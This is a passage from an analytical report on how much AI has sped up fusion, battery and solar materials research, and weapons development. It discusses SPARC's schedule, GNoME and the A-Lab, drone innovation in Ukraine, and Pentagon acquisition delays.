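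A less famous result from the same autumn may matter more to engineers, because it helps them decide how much heating equipment to buy for a reactor. Physicists discovered in 1982 that a plasma with enough heating suddenly switches to a state called H-mode, in which it holds its heat much better, but they couldn't reliably predict how much heating this takes. *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026) reports that researchers at EPFL, the Swiss technical university that runs TCV, now have a model that calculates it. Lee credits the physicists, and the model appears to be conventional plasma theory with no particular help from AI.

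AI could do more for stellarators by improving the design itself. Cadena and colleagues at the German company Proxima Fusion released a large set of simulated plasma shapes so that others could train and compare design programs. A good design can also make a plant easier to build. *Overview of the Helios Design* (Swanson, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stellarator plant with flat coils, which should be much easier to manufacture than the twisted coils of Wendelstein 7-X. If AI finds more designs like this, it could save time in manufacturing as well as design.

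### SPARC's schedule

Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), which grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2018, is building a tokamak called SPARC in Devens, Massachusetts. SPARC is an experiment and won't generate electricity. The company plans to follow it with a power plant called ARC in Virginia.

SPARC's main advantage is its magnets. If the ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure stays the same, fusion power per cubic metre rises with the fourth power of the magnetic field. SPARC's field at the centre of the plasma should be 12.2 teslas, compared with 5.3 for ITER, the international tokamak in France, so the same volume would produce about 28 times as much power ((12.2/5.3)⁴). SPARC can therefore be far smaller than ITER, and its designers' simulations predict a Q of about 11.

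The approach owes little to AI. Graziano (2026), in *How the Alcator C-Mod tokamak blazed the CFS trail to fusion power*, traces it to an older high-field machine at MIT, which set its last record in September 2016. It also depended on a superconducting tape that works in very strong magnetic fields, and manufacturers learned to make enough of it during the 2010s.

CFS has changed its dates for SPARC several times:

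| Date of announcement | Target for SPARC | Target for a power plant |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | None fixed | Within about 15 years |
| 2021 | Completed in 2025 | Early 2030s |
| 2024 | First plasma in 2026, net energy in 2027 | Early 2030s |
| January 2026 | First operation in 2027 | Early 2030s |

Construction of SPARC began in 2021. CFS installed the machine's base in March 2025 and the first of its 18 large D-shaped magnets in January 2026. At that point, it hoped to have all the magnets in place by the end of the summer. In August 2026, Shankland still described net energy as something SPARC would achieve in the future.

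A project that should have taken about four years will therefore take at least six. The delay came while AI was improving fastest. AI may still have helped, since a first-of-its-kind machine might have been even later without it, but any time it saved was less than the time the company lost elsewhere. CFS is still doing much better than ITER, which its partners once expected to start in 2016. ITER now plans to begin research in 2034 and use deuterium and tritium in 2039.

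ARC's target date has hardly moved, even though SPARC is two years late. CFS may have found ways to save time on ARC, or it may have less room for further delays. The company has at least started some of the work early. Proctor (2026), in *CFS Publishes Papers Validating Physics of ARC Fusion Power Plant*, reports that it published five peer-reviewed papers on ARC's physics in June. August (2026), in *Less Than 10 Years?*, reports that it has also applied to connect the plant to the grid in the 2030s.

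In January 2026, CFS, Nvidia and Siemens announced a "digital twin" of SPARC, a detailed computer model that engineers update with data from the real machine. CFS said the twin would compress years of manual experiments into weeks of virtual ones. This is the company's boldest claim about AI, and it is a forecast by companies that sell or use the software. A twin can already help engineers spot parts that won't fit together or plan the order of assembly. It can't yet include data on how SPARC's plasma behaves, because SPARC hasn't produced any plasma.

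The twin should be more useful once the machine is running. Suppose it would take 12 years to get from the start of SPARC's construction to ARC's first electricity, including two years of learning how to run SPARC. If the twin halved those two years, the total would fall to 11 years, a speed-up of about 1.09. The twin might also help designers avoid a mistake in ARC, which could save more than a year.

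Google DeepMind (2025) is also working with CFS. SPARC's team uses DeepMind's plasma simulator, TORAX, to plan experiments, and the two companies hope to train controllers before the machine starts. DeepMind describes making AI central to future power plants as a long-term vision, and has not yet claimed that its work will shorten SPARC's schedule.

### Work that AI can't do quickly

Magnets take a long time to make. SPARC alone needs thousands of kilometres of superconducting tape, which workers and machines have to wind, join, cool and test. ARC will need larger magnets. Software can catch defects and improve the factory's schedule, but the main limits on production are the number of machines and the supply of tape.

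Deuterium–tritium fusion produces neutrons with far more energy than typical neutrons in a fission reactor. They knock atoms out of place in the reactor's walls and create helium bubbles that make steel brittle. AI can suggest better alloys, but engineers need to know how those alloys hold up under years of bombardment, and no existing source produces enough neutrons of the right energy to test this properly. IFMIF-DONES, a European facility in Spain intended for these tests, will probably not be ready before the mid-2030s. Operators of the first plants will therefore have to replace some parts often and learn from the damage.

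Tritium is scarce because half of it decays every 12 years. A plant producing 1 gigawatt of fusion power would burn about 56 kilograms in a year of continuous operation, roughly twice the world's civilian stock. The plant must therefore make its own by surrounding the plasma with a "blanket" of lithium, which turns into tritium and helium when neutrons hit it. To make up for losses, the blanket has to produce more than one tritium atom for each one the plasma burns. Nobody has yet run a complete system of this kind, and SPARC won't have one. Simulations of the blanket are good, so the remaining uncertainty is mostly about pipes, leaks and how quickly operators can extract the tritium.

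Licensing has become easier, at least in the United States. In 2023 the five commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided to regulate fusion machines much as they do particle accelerators, instead of applying the rules for fission reactors. This could easily save a project more time than any AI tool has so far. Companies still need permits for their sites, radioactive materials and grid connections.

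### AI research or AI money

Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) reports that it raised another $1 billion in July 2026, bringing its total to $4 billion. The company had raised $863 million the year before. World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) reports that the new round was the largest for any fusion company since CFS's $1.8 billion round in 2021.

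Some of this money clearly comes from the AI boom. Dina (2026), in *Fusion's best-funded bet raised another $1bn*, says AI's enormous need for electricity has made fusion one of the most sought-after investments in technology. Google has invested in CFS and agreed in 2025 to buy 200 megawatts from ARC, half of its planned output. Nvidia's investment arm joined the 2025 funding round. Microsoft made a similar agreement in 2023 with Helion, another American company, which promised to deliver electricity from 2028.

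But CFS raised its largest round in 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. Without the last two rounds, the total is about $2.1 billion, so CFS raised slightly more than half its money before 2025. That was enough to start building SPARC and test its magnets. AI demand helps explain why investors are still funding a delayed project, and why the company can work on ARC before SPARC has run.

Money can shorten steps that better software barely speeds up. A company with more money can order parts earlier, build a second production line and prepare the site for its power plant while it finishes the experiment. Doing two steps at once can save more time than speeding up either one, but Amdahl's law as given earlier leaves this out because it assumes that steps happen one after another. The demand channel has therefore probably done more for fusion so far than the research channel. For example,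 if the latest funding lets CFS start serious work on ARC two years earlier, that would save more time than any use of AI that a fusion company has documented.

The money hasn't yet measurably improved the technology. Agreements to buy electricity pay little or nothing until a plant works, and costs can't fall with construction experience until companies have built some plants. The AI industry also needs power now, and it may lose interest in fusion if its own growth slows before the 2030s. CFS still targets the early 2030s, as it did in 2021, so the boom hasn't made that date earlier, though it may have kept it from slipping.

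AI's contribution to fusion will be easier to test once SPARC starts. In 2024 CFS planned for only about a year between SPARC's first plasma and net energy. JET, a large European tokamak, took eight years to go from its first plasma in 1983 to its first use of a deuterium-tritium mixture in 1991, and the American tokamak TFTR took 11. The comparison is rough because both teams deliberately delayed using tritium, which makes a machine radioactive and harder to repair. If CFS meets its schedule, the simulators and controllers will be part of the reason, along with decades of experience from older machines.

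## Materials for batteries and solar cells

It should be easier to speed up the development of batteries and solar panels than of fusion reactors. Companies already make batteries and solar panels by the million, and chemists can test a new material in a coin-sized cell. AI has made it easy to propose new materials, and robots can now make and measure some of them on their own. But battery packs cost more in 2026 than in 2025, and most of the long fall in battery and solar prices came before these tools existed.

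### From a predicted crystal to a factory

Most battery and solar materials are crystals, in which the atoms repeat in a regular pattern. A new one goes through roughly these steps:

| Step | What researchers have to show | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Computer prediction | The crystal should be stable and have the right properties | Minutes to days |
| Synthesis | They can make it, and its structure is the predicted one | Days to months |
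| Measurement | It conducts ions or absorbs light as well as they hoped | Days to weeks |
| Test device | It works in a small cell and ages slowly | Months to 2 years |
| Pilot line | They can make kilograms or tonnes of it, always the same | 2 to 5 years |
| Factory | Customers accept it, and it is cheap enough to sell | 2 to 5 years |

Some steps overlap, but the whole process often takes ten years or more. John Goodenough's group showed in 1980 that lithium cobalt oxide could work in a battery, and Sony sold the first lithium-ion batteries in 1991. In 2009, a Japanese team built the first solar cell from a perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light well. The British company Oxford PV announced its first commercial sale of perovskite panels in 2024.

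Sometimes the delay comes before anyone tests the material. Chemists had known about lithium iron phosphate (LFP) for decades, but no one tried it in a lithium-ion battery until 1996. The materials scientist Gerbrand Ceder told Scientific American that nobody had bothered to measure its voltage. A computer search could have shortened that delay by many years. Companies still needed about another decade to bring LFP cells to market.

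Suppose prediction, synthesis and the first measurements take one year of a ten-year project. Even if AI reduced that year to nothing, the project would be only 1.11 times as fast, by Amdahl's law.

AI can also shorten some of the later tests. A battery that takes an hour to charge and an hour to discharge needs 250 days to complete 3,000 cycles. In *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning* (2020), Peter Attia and colleagues trained a model to predict a cell's lifetime from its first 100 cycles. A second program used the predictions to choose which charging method to test next. The team found good methods among 224 candidates in 16 days. Testing every candidate until the cells wore out would have taken more than 500 days. That is a task speed-up of about 30 times, though few engineers would have tested all 224 to the end. The team had also trained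 the model on cells of the same type, and a new material may wear out differently.

### GNoME's 2.2 million crystals

In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its system GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration) had found 2.2 million new crystals. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) described this as a roughly tenfold increase in the number of known stable materials.

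A crystal is stable if its atoms can't reach a lower energy by rearranging themselves into other compounds. Researchers check this by calculating

ΔE = E − C(x)

where E is the crystal's energy per atom, x is its composition, and C(x) is the lowest energy per atom that any mixture of competing compounds could have with the same composition. A negative ΔE means that the crystal should be stable. The usual way to find E is density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical calculation that can take hours of computing for a single crystal.

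GNoME reduces the number of these calculations. A program produces candidates, more than a billion in total, by swapping elements in known crystals. A neural network estimates their energies and discards the unpromising ones. DFT then checks the rest, and the network learns from the results before the next round. The share of the network's selections that passed the check rose from less than 6 percent at the start to more than 80 percent after six rounds.

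When the new crystals were also compared with one another, 381,000 remained stable. Merchant and colleagues identified 528 of these as promising lithium-ion conductors, 25 times as many as an earlier search had found. GNoME clearly sped up the search for crystals that pass a DFT check, but it is much less clear that this helped anyone make a better battery.

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, the chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) found "scant evidence" of predictions that were all of new, credible and useful. They picked ten entries at random from the list of stable structures and found that each had essentially the same structure as a known compound. About 42,000 entries, or 11 percent, contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium, which would not be used in solar panels. But they thought the overall compositions were credible and the approach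 was sound.

Their most serious objection was about disorder. GNoME often predicts that two very similar elements will sit in separate places in the crystal. In a real sample they usually mix at random, and the result is often a compound that chemists already know. DFT misses this because it describes crystals at absolute zero, where entropy has no effect. When two elements share sites equally and at random, entropy lowers the free energy by

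k_B T ln 2

per site, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 1,000 °C this is about 76 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt). The ordered crystal forms at that temperature only if keeping the elements apart saves more energy than mixing them does. For neighbours in the periodic table such as dysprosium and holmium, it saves almost nothing.

*AI-Driven Expansion and Application of the Alexandria Database* (2025) estimates that 80 to 84 percent of GNoME's compounds would be disordered, compared with 25 to 31 percent in the Materials Project, an older database. GNoME has many crystals with four or five elements, which are more prone to disorder, but its three-element compounds have the same problem. Vitaliy Kurlin and colleagues at the University of Liverpool also found 1,224 pairs of exact duplicates in GNoME. According to *Duplicate structures haunt crystallography databases*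 (2025), more than a tenth of GNoME's stable crystals may be near duplicates of existing ones, and some critics want the GNoME paper retracted.

*Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, published by 404 Media, reported that DeepMind stood by all its claims. DeepMind said that GNoME is designed to reuse known structures with different elements, and that scientists around the world had independently made hundreds of the predicted crystals. The GNoME paper counts 736. These matches are good evidence that GNoME can predict real compounds, but not that it sped up their discovery, because the chemists made them without its help.

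### The A-Lab

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, automates the next step, synthesis. Its software proposes a recipe based on published ones, and robots mix the powders and heat them. An X-ray machine records a diffraction pattern, which depends on how the atoms are arranged, and another program uses the pattern to identify the compounds in the sample. If the target compound is missing, the software tries a different recipe.

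The A-Lab's first results came out at the same time as GNoME's. Chemistry World reports that the lab ran for 17 days and that its developers claimed 41 new compounds from 58 attempts. Robert Palgrave of University College London soon questioned the X-ray analysis, and he, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and their colleagues concluded that the lab had made no new materials. In about two thirds of the claimed successes, the elements had probably mixed instead of taking their predicted places. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) gives the example of MgTi₂NiO₆, which was predicted to be an ordered crystal. The sample looked more like the disordered version that chemists already knew.

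Ceder, who led the project, first replied that a person could analyse the samples better than the software had. He added that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve, according to VentureBeat. About two years later, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues wrote in *Author Correction* that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They had checked the diffraction patterns by hand and upheld 36 of 40 successes; the other four were inconclusive. They also dropped one further compound because it had been in the software's training data.

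The correction does not fully settle the dispute, because the A-Lab team counts a partly disordered version of the target as a success, while Palgrave and Schoop count it as a failure. The A-Lab did show that robots can make about two compounds a day from a list, which is faster than most chemists work. That is a task speed-up in synthesis, though nobody timed chemists on the same targets.

### Thirty-four predictions in a furnace

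In November 2026, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues released a stricter test, *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*. They used an electric arc to melt together the ingredients of each of 34 compounds that three large databases list as stable or nearly stable, then examined the results with X-rays.

| Result | Compounds |
|---|---|
| Formed a structure that a database predicts to be stable | 6 |
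| Formed a different ordered structure | 2 |
| Formed a disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Formed another disordered mixture | 1 |
| Separated into other compounds | 11 |
| Did not form the predicted structure, result unclear | 4 |

Only three of the six compounds in the first row were clearly new. Two had appeared in older papers that the databases had missed, and one had a structure already known for the same three elements. The three new compounds all contain platinum, so they are unlikely to make batteries cheaper.

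Arc melting is quick but crude, and a slower method might have produced some of the others. The results also depend heavily on the choice of targets. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe an earlier group that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds from one well-understood chemical family, and another that made none of 15. AI predictions may therefore save chemists a lot of time when they work with families they already understand, but could waste their time on other compounds.

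Better models could filter out some of the failures. One existing model estimates from a chemical formula how likely the elements are to mix. It gave all three new compounds a probability of 20 percent or less, and most of the compounds that turned out disordered more than 50 percent. But it gave equally low probabilities to many compounds that broke down into other compounds.

### The study that MIT disowned

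For several months, a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, seemed to be the best evidence that AI speeds up materials research. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* appeared in November 2024. It described a large American company with more than 1,000 researchers, whose teams had supposedly received an AI tool at different, randomly chosen times. The tool proposed new materials, and the researchers decided which to test.

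This design would have allowed a comparison of teams that had the tool with similar teams still waiting for it. According to The Decoder's (2025) summary, researchers with AI discovered 44 percent more materials, filed 39 percent more patents and produced 17 percent more product innovations. The figures were easy to believe, partly because the gains were smaller for products than for laboratory discoveries, as Amdahl's law would suggest.

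The paper became famous before any journal had published it. *The Economist* and *The Wall Street Journal* covered it, and the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service cited it, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor praised it but later raised concerns about it with MIT, which began a confidential review.

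In May 2025 MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) says Toner-Rodgers was no longer at the university. MIT has cited student privacy laws in not disclosing what was wrong with the data. Acemoglu and Autor said nobody should rely on the findings.

No study of similar scope has replaced the withdrawn one. The remaining evidence covers single steps, such as GNoME's hit rate, Attia's battery tests and the A-Lab's output, and doesn't show how many more products a company gets from using AI. The withdrawal leaves that effect as uncertain as it was before November 2024, and doesn't show that the effect is zero.

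### Self-driving laboratories and start-ups

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses each experiment based on earlier results and robots carry it out. The A-Lab is one example, and newer ones do more to test what they make. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes how Edward Sargent and colleagues made metal catalysts for turning carbon dioxide into other chemicals and tested 30 of them in two hours inside small working cells. At Carnegie Mellon University, robots serve more than 80 instruments in a shared 60,000-square-foot laboratory.

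Several groups are doing similar work on electrolytes, the part of a battery that ions travel through. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) describes Clio, a University of Michigan system that mixes liquid electrolytes and measures how well they conduct. Liquids suit robots well because mixing them takes minutes and needs no furnace. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) applies the approach to air-sensitive solid lithium compounds, and *Combining physical models with dynamically acquired experimental information* (2026) applies it to NASICON, another family of solid conductors.

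Solid electrolytes could make batteries safer and let them store more energy. They need high conductivity, but they also have to stay in contact with both electrodes, which swell and shrink over thousands of cycles. The review *Breaking Bottlenecks in Solid Electrolyte Discovery with Large Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026) still describes a fully integrated autonomous laboratory for these materials as a future prospect.

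The newest AI agents can choose a material to test within minutes. In *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*, Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026) connected the commercial model Claude Opus 5.5 to their database of about 15 million DFT calculations and asked it for a cheap, non-toxic solar material that nobody had tried in a cell. It proposed Sr₂ZnP₂ in 4 minutes and 20 seconds. It rejected SrSnS₂ because the reaction that makes it releases only 6 meV per atom, so the strontium and tin would probably mix.

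Chemists have made Sr₂ZnP₂ once, in 2011, and half of the zinc sites were empty. Nobody has put it in a solar cell. Pires and colleagues point out that materials science has no equivalent of a proof assistant, and that checking a synthesis takes a laboratory and often weeks of work. Typical errors in density functional theory (DFT) are about as large as the margins by which most compounds are predicted to be stable, so more DFT calculations can't settle whether those compounds are stable.

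In a project that Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory announced in January 2024, AI and other software narrowed 32 million candidate materials to 18 in about 80 hours. Chemists then made a predicted material, a solid electrolyte in which sodium replaces much of the lithium, and used it in a prototype battery that could light a bulb. The whole project took almost nine months, so the computer search took about 1 percent of the time.

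None of these laboratory results has become a product yet, but well-funded start-ups hope to change that. Periodic Labs, co-founded by Ekin Dogus Cubuk of the GNoME team, raised $300 million in 2025 to build autonomous laboratories, before it had a material to sell. Mitra Chem, a Californian battery company, says machine learning can cut the time from laboratory to production by more than 90 percent. Its main material is LFP, an old compound, so most of any time it saves will come from improving the recipe and manufacturing. That may be the better business, since the slowest steps come after discovery.

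### Battery and solar prices

If AI had sped up battery technology as a whole, prices should have started to fall faster. They have done the opposite. The research firm BloombergNEF surveys the average price of lithium-ion packs every year:

| Year | Price per kilowatt-hour, as first reported | Change after inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $139 | – |
| 2024 | $115 | −20% |
| 2025 | $108 | −8% |
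| 2026 | $117 | +5% |

The last change looks too small because it is calculated from the 2025 price in 2026 dollars, which is $111 (EconoTimes, *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026*, 2026). BloombergNEF (2025) puts the fall in price between 2010 and 2025 at 93 percent after inflation, or about 16 percent a year. Between 2023 and 2026, when GNoME and its successors appeared, prices fell by an average of about 8 percent a year.

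A compound that GNoME predicted in 2023 would probably not have reached a pilot line by now, so this doesn't mean that AI failed. The recent changes have other causes. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes that year's fall to excess factory capacity, fierce competition and the shift to LFP. The IEA (International Energy Agency) also credits more efficient manufacturing. AI may have helped some factories become more efficient, but battery researchers first tried LFP in 1996.

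Kothari reports in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up* that tariffs, taxes and demand for energy storage pushed battery prices up in 2026. Storage packs rose 23 percent to $89, and electric car packs rose 2 percent to $104. AI data centres are among the buyers of storage, so their demand may have made batteries slightly more expensive for now. Larger orders could still bring costs down later as manufacturers gain experience. BloombergNEF expects the average price to fall again in 2027.

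Solar prices fell even further without AI's help. In today's money, a module cost roughly $100 per watt in the mid-1970s and well under 50 cents by 2020. Nearly all modules still use silicon, the material of the first practical solar cell in 1954. Prices fell because of thinner wafers, better cell designs and much larger factories. In 2024 Chinese factories sold modules for around 10 cents per watt, often at a loss, so a further fall would reflect the glut of modules more than progress in research.

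### Land, taxes and grid connections

Cheaper materials also matter less when the battery or module is a small part of the total cost. If modules make up a quarter of the cost of a solar farm, even free modules would cut the total by only a quarter. The rest of the cost is land, labour, steel, cables and a grid connection.

Trade policy can affect battery prices more than years of materials research. The average battery pack costs $88 in China and $145 in North America, about 65 percent more. The price of a single raw material also matters. Tian Qingjun of the Chinese company Envision says the price of lithium carbonate has dropped from about 210,000 yuan a tonne to about 80,000, and he expects this alone to cut the cost of storage systems by more than 15 percent (陆, 2026, *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？*).

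Cheap batteries don't guarantee a profitable project either. Storage plants in China's better regions charge and discharge about 350 times a year, but those in most regions do so only 150 to 250 times. If each cycle earns the same, a plant with 200 cycles a year takes 1.75 times as long to recover its cost as one with 350. Developers in China also struggle with the price of land, and they have to buy more of it because fire rules require wide gaps between batteries. A material that can't catch fire might allow smaller gaps, but only after regulators had tested it and changed the rules.

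Power projects in the United States can wait longer for a grid connection than they take to build. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical project completed in 2023 took about five years from connection request to commercial operation, compared with less than two years for projects built between 2000 and 2007. Google and PJM, the largest American grid operator, announced in 2025 that they would use AI to process these requests faster. Faster processing could bring solar power to customers sooner than a new solar material would, but utilities would still have to build the lines and substations that new projects need.

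## Drones, major weapons programmes and cyber weapons

A weapon can use AI even if AI played no part in its development. A drone may carry software that recognises a truck and steers towards it. The Pentagon's Maven system, which began in 2017 as a project to analyse drone footage, helps soldiers find and choose targets. Software like this can make an attack faster, but its use isn't evidence that AI helped engineers finish the drone or the missile any sooner.

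*AI and International Security*, a paper for OpenAI by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), makes a similar distinction. It sets aside image recognition and targeting and considers how general-purpose models might affect science, planning and intelligence. It lists as an open question when and how AI will speed up militarily important research.

So far, AI's effect on the speed of weapons development depends on the kind of weapon. Small drones now change within weeks, mostly for reasons other than AI. Major American weapons take about 12 years to reach their first users, and that time has been growing. In weapons-related work, AI has most clearly sped up the search for software flaws, which attackers can sometimes turn into weapons.

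### Drones in Ukraine

In 2022, a new battlefield technology in Ukraine lasted about seven months before it was replaced, according to The Strategist. That lifespan fell to five or six months in 2023, three or four months in 2024, and four to six weeks by early 2025. *Innovation Under Fire* (Phachulia, 2026) describes development cycles shrinking from years to weeks or even days.

These figures measure how long a design stays in service, not how long it takes to develop. Soldiers may stop using a drone because the enemy has learned to jam it, and its replacement may be no more effective than the old one was on its first day. Still, soldiers could not replace equipment every few weeks unless manufacturers had new designs to send.

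In *Mapping the MilTech War*, Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026) count eight phases of change in flying drones over four years. One of the most important was the move in 2024 to connecting drones to their pilots with long fibre-optic cables. Radio jammers can't interrupt a signal that travels through a cable, so much of both sides' jamming equipment did not work against these drones. This change did not require AI, and fibre-optic cable is an old technology.

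*User Innovation in Military Drone Development* (Berthelsen and Hartmann, 2026) is the best account of where the pace comes from. Berthelsen and Hartmann find that frontline soldiers have been a major source of new designs and new uses for old ones. Many of these soldiers were engineers or programmers before the war. They work with repair shops close to the front, and their commanders tolerate experiments that most armies would forbid. Manufacturers join soldiers' online forums, send staff to live with drone units and hire former pilots, so they hear about problems quickly and can test solutions almost at once.

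Berthelsen and Hartmann name five conditions that made this possible:

1. The army's culture changed to allow experiments.
2. The army put technically skilled people into frontline roles.
3. It concentrated the most inventive of them in a few leading units.
4. Soldiers shared their needs and inventions with companies that could use them.
5. Companies specialised in products that soldiers could adapt, such as standard parts and add-on modules.

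AI design tools are not on the list. Their absence is useful but inconclusive evidence, because the two researchers relied on news coverage and published reports from a country that controls information about its war. It is also harder for outsiders to notice a company using AI to write code than a soldier soldering equipment by hand.

Cheap parts and competition also matter. Ukraine has more than 2,000 arms manufacturers and military technology firms, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). CSIS's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* explains that these companies pay for their own early prototypes, and the army first gets involved when a drone is ready for testing in battle. The army therefore doesn't have to decide years in advance which idea will succeed.

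Russia has reached a similar pace. Since 2022 it has been making the Geran, its version of an Iranian attack drone. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* attributes the drone's rapid changes to factories running competing design programmes, Chinese electronics bought off the shelf, and constant feedback from the battlefield. The two armies have very different arms industries, which suggests that both sped up because each had to keep responding to the other's changes.

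The timing also suggests that AI isn't the main cause. Replacement cycles had already fallen to a few weeks by early 2025, when AI was still slowing down the experienced programmers in METR's trial. AI tools are much better now, and jamming and its countermeasures depend heavily on software, so AI may be contributing more in 2026. But if software takes one week of a five-week cycle, writing it ten times faster would shorten the cycle by less than a week. The makers would still have to get parts, build the drones, transport them and see how they performed at the front.

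AI guidance has been one of the slower parts of a drone to develop. Ukrainian companies began working on it in mid-2023 to get past Russian jamming, and Trench Art (2026), a military newsletter, judged in May 2026 that it was only beginning to shape the battlefield. Other parts of the drones changed many times in those nearly three years. Russian developers took about 11 months to take their AI-guided Tyuvik drone from first tests to serial production, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

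CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that AI replaces 99 percent of the human labour in some military intelligence work, such as extracting information from sound and text. If similar software can sort through drone footage and find out why attacks failed, manufacturers could correct their designs sooner. However, Kostiuk and colleagues describe the main benefit as faster decisions by commanders, not faster engineering.

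Oleksandr Yakovenko, who founded the Ukrainian drone maker TAF Industries, says that Ukrainian firms improve their products weekly, while European defence companies need three to five years to certify even a minor upgrade. He has an obvious interest in the comparison, but even if he exaggerates severalfold, the difference in speed between the two ways of buying weapons is much larger than any speedup AI has so far brought to hardware development.

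### Twelve years to a first delivery

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviews the Pentagon's largest weapons programmes every year. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of them, which the Pentagon expects to cost more than $2.4 trillion in total. GAO found that major programmes now take an average of just over 12 years from their start to reach "initial operational capability", which usually means that some units have the weapon and can use and maintain it.

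| GAO assessment | Average time to first delivery |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Over 10 years, for programmes that had yet to deliver |
| 2025 | Almost 12 years |
| 2026 | Just over 12 years |

The 2024 figure comes from a passage quoted in Liberty Nation News' *Pentagon Ponderously Slow to Field Weapons*. The three figures are only roughly comparable, partly because the list of programmes changes every year. In the 2026 assessment, the 43 programmes that had delivered took an average of 132 months, or 11 years. Another 17 had yet to deliver and were expected to take an average of 149 months, or about 12.4 years. The average for all 60 is about 11.4 years, so the figure of just over 12 seems to describe the 17 that had yet to deliver.

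Their dates may well slip further. GAO found eight programmes that had postponed earlier steps, such as the start of testing, without changing their first delivery dates. Six others had no date because they were working out a new one. GAO therefore expects the average to rise.

AI improved fastest in these same years, but the averages are weak evidence of its effect. A weapon that reached its first users in 2025 after 11 years of work began development in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT, so AI could have helped only near the end.

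### Why weapons take so long

The delay often starts before any engineering. Officials traditionally fix a weapon's requirements, cost and schedule years in advance, so engineers may have to meet requirements that no longer make sense. The US Army spent more than seven years developing the M-10 Booker, an armoured vehicle, before cancelling it as part of a drive to stop buying obsolete systems. Faster design tools might have produced the Booker earlier, but they would not have given the army a reason to keep it.

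Budgeting adds to the problem because the Pentagon has to secure money for a programme before anyone fully understands what the weapon should do, as Legis1 explains in a summary of GAO's findings. Officials then have a reason to sign large contracts quickly, because otherwise another programme may get the money, and they can end up committed to a design that doesn't work. The army has made three attempts at an augmented-reality headset in eight years, according to GAO. The manufacturer made nearly 10,000 of the first two versions, which do not meet soldiers' needs and will mostly go into storage.

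Many programmes also begin with technology that isn't ready. The Pentagon's faster route, the "middle tier of acquisition", is supposed to take no more than five years, but 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies. The F-15EX fighter entered with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years. For the XM30 combat vehicle, however, the army did not identify the technologies the design depended on until seven years after the programme joined the fast route.

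Testing and production take up much of the remaining time. Engineers have to build prototypes, test them in realistic conditions and correct the faults before suppliers and workers can make the weapon in quantity. The first Columbia-class submarine, which will carry nuclear missiles, is at least 18 months behind its contracted delivery date. People still have to weld the hull even if an AI model plans the shipyard's work.

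AI could save more time in detailed design. The US Navy cut its Constellation frigate programme from 20 ships to two in November 2025 after years of unstable designs. GAO had earlier urged the navy to consider finishing the design before starting to build the second ship. Better tools might have let engineers finish the design sooner and avoid some of the changes during construction. AI could also save time on paperwork, particularly as most programmes told GAO they were short of staff and were not replacing people who left.

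Software can be slow to develop too. The air force spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on OCX, a new control system for GPS satellites, before its head of acquisition recommended cancelling it in late 2025. The developers had not taken account of user feedback, and unresolved problems piled up. AI could have written some of the code faster, but writing code wasn't the only cause of the delay.

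The Pentagon hopes that AI will change this. Its AI strategy of January 2026 includes a project called Open Arsenal, which is meant to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons in hours instead of years. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to run its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists there and at two other nuclear laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The Department of Energy, which oversees all three, leads the Genesis Mission, which aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

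These targets and examples of use are not evidence that a warhead or missile was finished sooner, and the laboratories have good reasons not to publish the dates that could show it. A programme will also struggle to get much out of an AI model if it lacks good digital records of its own weapon, and GAO found that few programmes had a digital twin that fully met its recommended practices.

In a thought experiment, Pruet and colleagues suppose that by 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times as fast. By 2040, researchers would have made a century's worth of progress, and the last of the 12 planned Columbia submarines would not yet have gone on its first patrol. The United States relies on these submarines because they are hard to find, so a breakthrough in detection could weaken nuclear deterrence.

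A tenfold speed-up of a whole field is a lot to assume. By Amdahl's law, AI would have to speed up at least 90 percent of the work, even if that part then took no time. But detecting submarines involves building sensors and testing them at sea, often for months. Even a much smaller speed-up, though, could make a weapon obsolete if it takes 12 years to arrive and then has to serve for decades.

### The PHP emergency

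Researchers can look for software flaws, and write and test the code that exploits them, on ordinary computers. This work needs no factory or test range, so AI can help with most of it.

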